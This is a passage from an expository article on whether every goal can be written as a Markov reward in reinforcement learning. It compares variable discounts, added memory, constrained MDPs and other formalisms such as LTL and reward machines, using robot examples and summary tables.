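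A constant discount γ would fail because a dry step followed by a wet one has utility −1 only if γ = 1, while two wet steps in a row have utility −1 only if γ = 0. The variable discount works only if the constraint is the whole goal. If the robot can still earn rewards for deliveries after getting wet, a discount of 0 would exclude them from the utility, and the designer would need the flag again.

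This case also shows a small error in the paper. Bowling and colleagues state that, if discounts can be any non-negative number, the fifth axiom is equivalent to an earlier "memoryless" axiom by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Under that axiom, adding the same first step to two histories never changes which is better. A wet first step makes all histories equally bad, so the maintenance constraint violates the memoryless axiom, although it satisfies the fifth. The proof of equivalence assumes that discounts are above zero.

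"Dock at some point" also passes on its own, with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0 for docking. But "dock at some point and stay dry throughout" fails:

| History | Utility | Utility with a docking step in front |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 |
| Get wet | 0 | 0 |

Both histories have utility 0 because the robot hasn't docked in either. Adding a docking step at the start makes only one of them a success, so the points can't lie on one line. One bit of memory is enough to fix this. If the state records whether the robot has docked, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the first docking and −1 for getting wet afterwards, with a discount of 0 after any wet step.

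If the robot only has to stay dry until it docks, it needs no memory. Docking earns 1, getting wet earns 0, and the discount is 0 after either. Likewise, if we ignore the noon deadline in the parcel example, "keep the door locked" passes the test when it means "locked until the delivery" and fails when it means "locked forever".

Two other goals can't be expressed as sums of rewards, for related reasons. The first is to keep the lowest level as high as possible. A first step at level 2 leaves minimums of 1 and 2 unchanged but reduces a minimum of 3 to 2, so the new minimum plotted against the old one is not a straight line. The second is to choose different actions in two states. Choosing *a* first makes *b* the better second action, and choosing *b* first makes *a* better. In a sum of rewards, a first step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse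 their order, because γ(*t*) is never negative.

### Is the reward hypothesis false?

Skalse and Abate titled an earlier paper on their results *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022). They base their case on three kinds of task that are easy to describe and that people have good reasons to set.

The first kind of task has several objectives. Suppose a robot serves two hospital wards and must maximize the average service in the worse-served ward. Serving only one ward scores 0, while choosing a ward by coin toss each day scores 0.5. Under any weighted sum of the two wards' rewards, the coin toss scores the average of the two one-ward policies, so it can't score higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward ranks policies correctly for a task with several objectives, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. They compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist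 John Harsanyi, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The second kind involves risk. A cautious agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the payoff. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this effect with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant, so one cannot be a curved function of the other.

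The third kind is the modal task, such as staying able to return to the start, for which no single reward works in every environment.

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all of these theorems and still dispute the conclusion. Take risk first. If the discount may vary, one standard form of caution does have a Markov reward. Let the utility of a total payoff *G* be 1 − e^(−0.2*G*). The certain 5 is then worth 0.63 and the gamble 0.44. For a step with payoff *x*, this utility satisfies the recursion with

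*r* = 1 − e^(−0.2*x*) and γ = e^(−0.2*x*),

so each payoff reduces the weight of later ones. This works for undiscounted totals of payoffs that are never negative. Skalse and Abate's result concerns discounted returns with a fixed discount, so the two don't conflict.

Bowling and colleagues discuss another form of caution, in which the agent maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. To do this, it must remember what it received. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state overcomes it.

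That is true of the best policy but not of the whole ranking. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance and the agent always chooses 1 after receiving 0. If it chooses 1 after receiving 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, its score is 1, 0.5 or 0.5, respectively. Any expected utility is linear in that probability, so it can't fall between 0 and 0.5 and then have the same value at 0.5 and 1. The variance penalty therefore violates the independence axiom, and adding memory doesn't change this.

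Bowling and colleagues defend the axioms in the case of constrained MDPs. They propose sequential consistency, a weaker requirement than independence. Under it, the best way to continue from a history must not depend on histories that could have happened but didn't. Constrained MDPs violate this requirement, as the delivery robot did when it took the fast route only because it might have taken the safe one. Bowling and colleagues compare this to a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 after 100 days. They consider sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence.

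They also don't count some tasks as goals. Under their assumptions, two policies that produce the same histories are equally good, so a goal can't depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. In their view, goals come before any particular environment, and intelligence involves working out how to achieve them. If a goal were just a list of acceptable policies, the agent would have nothing to work out.

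Completeness, the axiom that any two lotteries can be compared, can also be challenged. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that rule out such incomparability.

### What counts as the state

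Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the discount and the state. The table applies three standards to the same goals, over all conceivable histories:

| Goal | Fixed discount, original state | Variable discount, original state | Variable discount, added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never get wet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential caution about an undiscounted total | No | Yes | Yes |
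| Dock by a deadline | No | No | Yes |
| Dock and stay dry throughout | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the lowest level high | No | No | Yes |
| Stay able to return | No | No | Only if the state records what is possible |
| Cap the probability of a violation | No | No | No |

Skalse and Abate use something close to the first standard, and Bowling and colleagues allow the third. Sutton originally stated the hypothesis without a fixed discount or a particular state, so "false" is too strong for goals that a richer state can express. But if the designer can add anything to the state, the hypothesis tells us very little about ordinary rewards, because any expected utility over trajectories has a Markov reward when the state is the full history.

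Skalse and Abate similarly observe that in a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state already records the history and a reward can express any curved function of the return. They don't regard this as a solution, because the designer would need a detailed map of the environment and the reward would fail in other environments.

The reply to modal tasks has the same weakness. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does, but the designer would still have to find out which doors lock. Adding memory also requires that the agent can access it, and Abel and colleagues leave open the case where the designer doesn't know how the agent represents the state.

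There is a principled way to decide how much memory a goal needs. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts from preferences over complete histories and merges two histories of the same length if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- They are equally good under every shared plan for the future.
- They remain equally good under such plans after any shared next step.

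Haskell proves that the result is the smallest memory that supports a step-by-step evaluation of the preferences. For a battery whose lowest charge matters, the test would keep the lowest charge so far but not when it occurred. No separate clock is needed, because the method never merges histories of different lengths. This supports the defenders' view that the right state depends on both the goal and the physical environment. However, the method assumes that a plan that is best in every possible next state is also best beforehand, so it doesn't help with the cap.

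The axioms can also be relaxed without giving up recursion. The lexicographic objectives of Shakerinava and colleagues, which drop continuity, follow the same recursion as a single reward if they satisfy a version of the fifth axiom with a fixed discount γ. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a goal that depends only on the return and satisfies the first four axioms also satisfies this version of the fifth if and only if multiplying all returns by γ leaves its comparisons unchanged. A target range such as −1 to 1 fails this condition, which is why their stock method had trouble with it.

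### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho approach the dispute through linguistics, which separates the form of a sentence from its meaning. They treat reward as notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two quite different rewards can also mean the same thing, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

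On this view, Markov reward is one of many languages for goals, and the useful questions are which preferences it can express and how easy it makes planning and learning. Both sides' theorems can be true because they concern different languages. Skalse and Abate show that there are some preferences that the standard language cannot express, while Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a slightly larger language covers.

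Abel and Ho also emphasise that people combine goals, for example joining "run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" into "run the Boston marathon without getting injured". If an injury after the race also counts, this has the same structure as docking and staying dry. By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, each part has a Markov reward on the original state, but the combination doesn't, even though it is easy to put into words.

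The distinction doesn't settle which preferences count as goals. Abel and Ho suspect that every account of goals that relates to experience can be stated as some preference relation, but they leave the choice of axioms open. A critic who rejects complete rankings and a defender who requires them would still disagree, though at least about what "goal" means.

Their paper lists 11 goal languages and labels eight of them more expressive than Markov reward. The label is misleading for average reward, which can express some goals that discounted reward can't but misses some that discounted reward can express.

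### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues worked out such relations for 17 formalisms, a total of 289 ordered pairs. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. Many pairs turn out to be incomparable, because each member can express something the other can't:

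- Markov rewards and reward machines give policies scores that change smoothly as the policy changes. Scores from LTL and average reward can jump, as the probability of staying dry forever did.
- LTL can't rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1. If three routes take 3, 4 and 5 steps, at least two must tie. A Markov reward can rank all three.
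- Average reward ignores any finite beginning. It can't distinguish a robot that has always been dry from one that got wet once at the start, but G *dry* can.
- A function applied to the expected return can express "succeed at least half the time, and beyond that it doesn't matter". No utility assigned to single trajectories can, since it would always favour a higher chance of success.

Regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, is also incomparable with reward machines, LTL and average reward. For example, a bonus for randomness can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Shao ranks reward machines below LTL because reward machines can't express requirements on infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues rank neither above the other, because reward machines can give graded scores.

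Some of the more powerful formalisms rank highly because of mathematical tricks. A function of a single discounted return can express any utility over trajectories, provided that every trajectory has a different return. For instance, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.4, the return encodes the whole sequence of actions. But by step 40, an action changes the return by only about 10⁻¹⁶, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Another result requires a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 144 rewards for the robot's six cells. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest repeating the comparison with limits on precision and the number of rewards.

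The restriction to stationary policies matters more for deadlines. In the walk-or-shortcut task, the chance of arriving on time and the ordinary discounted return both rise as a stationary policy takes the shortcut more often, so the discounted reward ranks every stationary policy correctly. But the best policy depends on the time left, so it isn't stationary and the ranking doesn't include it.

The restriction to stationary policies also changes which formalisms can express more than others. Among stationary policies, rankings based on visit frequencies can express everything that reward machines can, but this is no longer true when policies have memory. In the two-state task, an agent that tosses a coin at every step has the same visit frequencies as one that tosses it once and then alternates, but a reward machine that remembers the last action gives them different returns. Subramani and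 colleagues show that all their negative results carry over to policies with memory, but whether several of the positive ones do is unsettled.

They also raise the objection that someone who accepts the continuity and independence axioms might see little to gain from the more expressive formalisms. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of lotteries that no trajectory utility can express must violate at least one of those axioms. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that break the axioms are reasonable, but the regulator's cap on violations suggests that some are.

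### The eight cases side by side

In the table, "what fails" refers to a Markov reward on the original state.

| Case | What fails | What repairs it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal by a fixed deadline | The right action depends on the time left | A clock in the state | The number of states grows with the deadline |
| Time limits between events | The reward depends on earlier events and when they happened | A reward machine with clocks | States multiply with each clock, and event labels must be reliable |
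| Keep a condition true throughout | With a fixed discount, repeated violations count more than once | A failure flag, or a discount of 0 at the first violation | At most twice as many states, but the designer must still weigh safety against the task |
| Keep the lowest level high | The value of a gamble depends on the lowest level so far | The running minimum in the state | One extra number to track, and feedback that can be rare |
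| Make consistent choices, or stay able to return | Good policies can be mixed into bad ones, and histories don't show what was possible | The last action or direction in the state; for returning, a map or learned estimates | A few times as many states; for returning, risky exploration or detailed knowledge |
| Cap the probability of failure | No expected utility fits, because the cap breaks independence and continuity | A constrained MDP | The best policy may have to randomise, and learning can swing between extremes |
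| "Eventually" and "forever" | Discounting changes the goal, and no fixed number of steps settles it | An automaton with suitable rewards, or a discounted version of the goal | No general learning guarantee for the original goal, and settings that depend on unknown probabilities |
| Goals learned from behaviour or instructions | A model that scores single transitions can't learn what depends on the past | A reward model with memory, or an inferred formula or reward machine | More data, and often several goals that fit it equally well |
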